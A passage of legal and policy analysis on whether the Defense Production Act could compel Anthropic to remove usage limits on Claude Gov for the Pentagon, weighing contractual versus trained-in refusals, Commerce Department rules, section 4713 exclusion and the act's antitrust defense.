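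Whether the act could have removed the two red lines depends partly on how Anthropic enforced them. On the Department's systems it did so only by contract, so officials could have demanded the same Claude Gov on different terms. The Commerce Department's rules under the act allow a company to reject an order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment. Anthropic could have argued that a usage limit is such a term. That argument would be stronger for a uniform red line, which every customer accepts, than for a restriction written only for the Pentagon. But a court might decide that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery.

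A limit trained into the model would be harder to remove this way. The rules also let a company turn down an order for something it does not supply, and a version of Claude without the refusals might count as a new product that Anthropic would have to build. Under the appeals court's reading of section 4713, however, a trained refusal justifies exclusion, so building a red line into the model helps a lab resist an order to sell but weakens its case against a ban.

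The Defense Production Act also contains an antitrust defense. It protects competitors from antitrust claims over what they do under a voluntary agreement to help national defense, provided that the government has approved the agreement and supervises it. Labs could in theory use that provision to adopt common limits on military AI and be open about how firmly they had committed to them, but they would need the consent of the administration whose uses they meant to limit.
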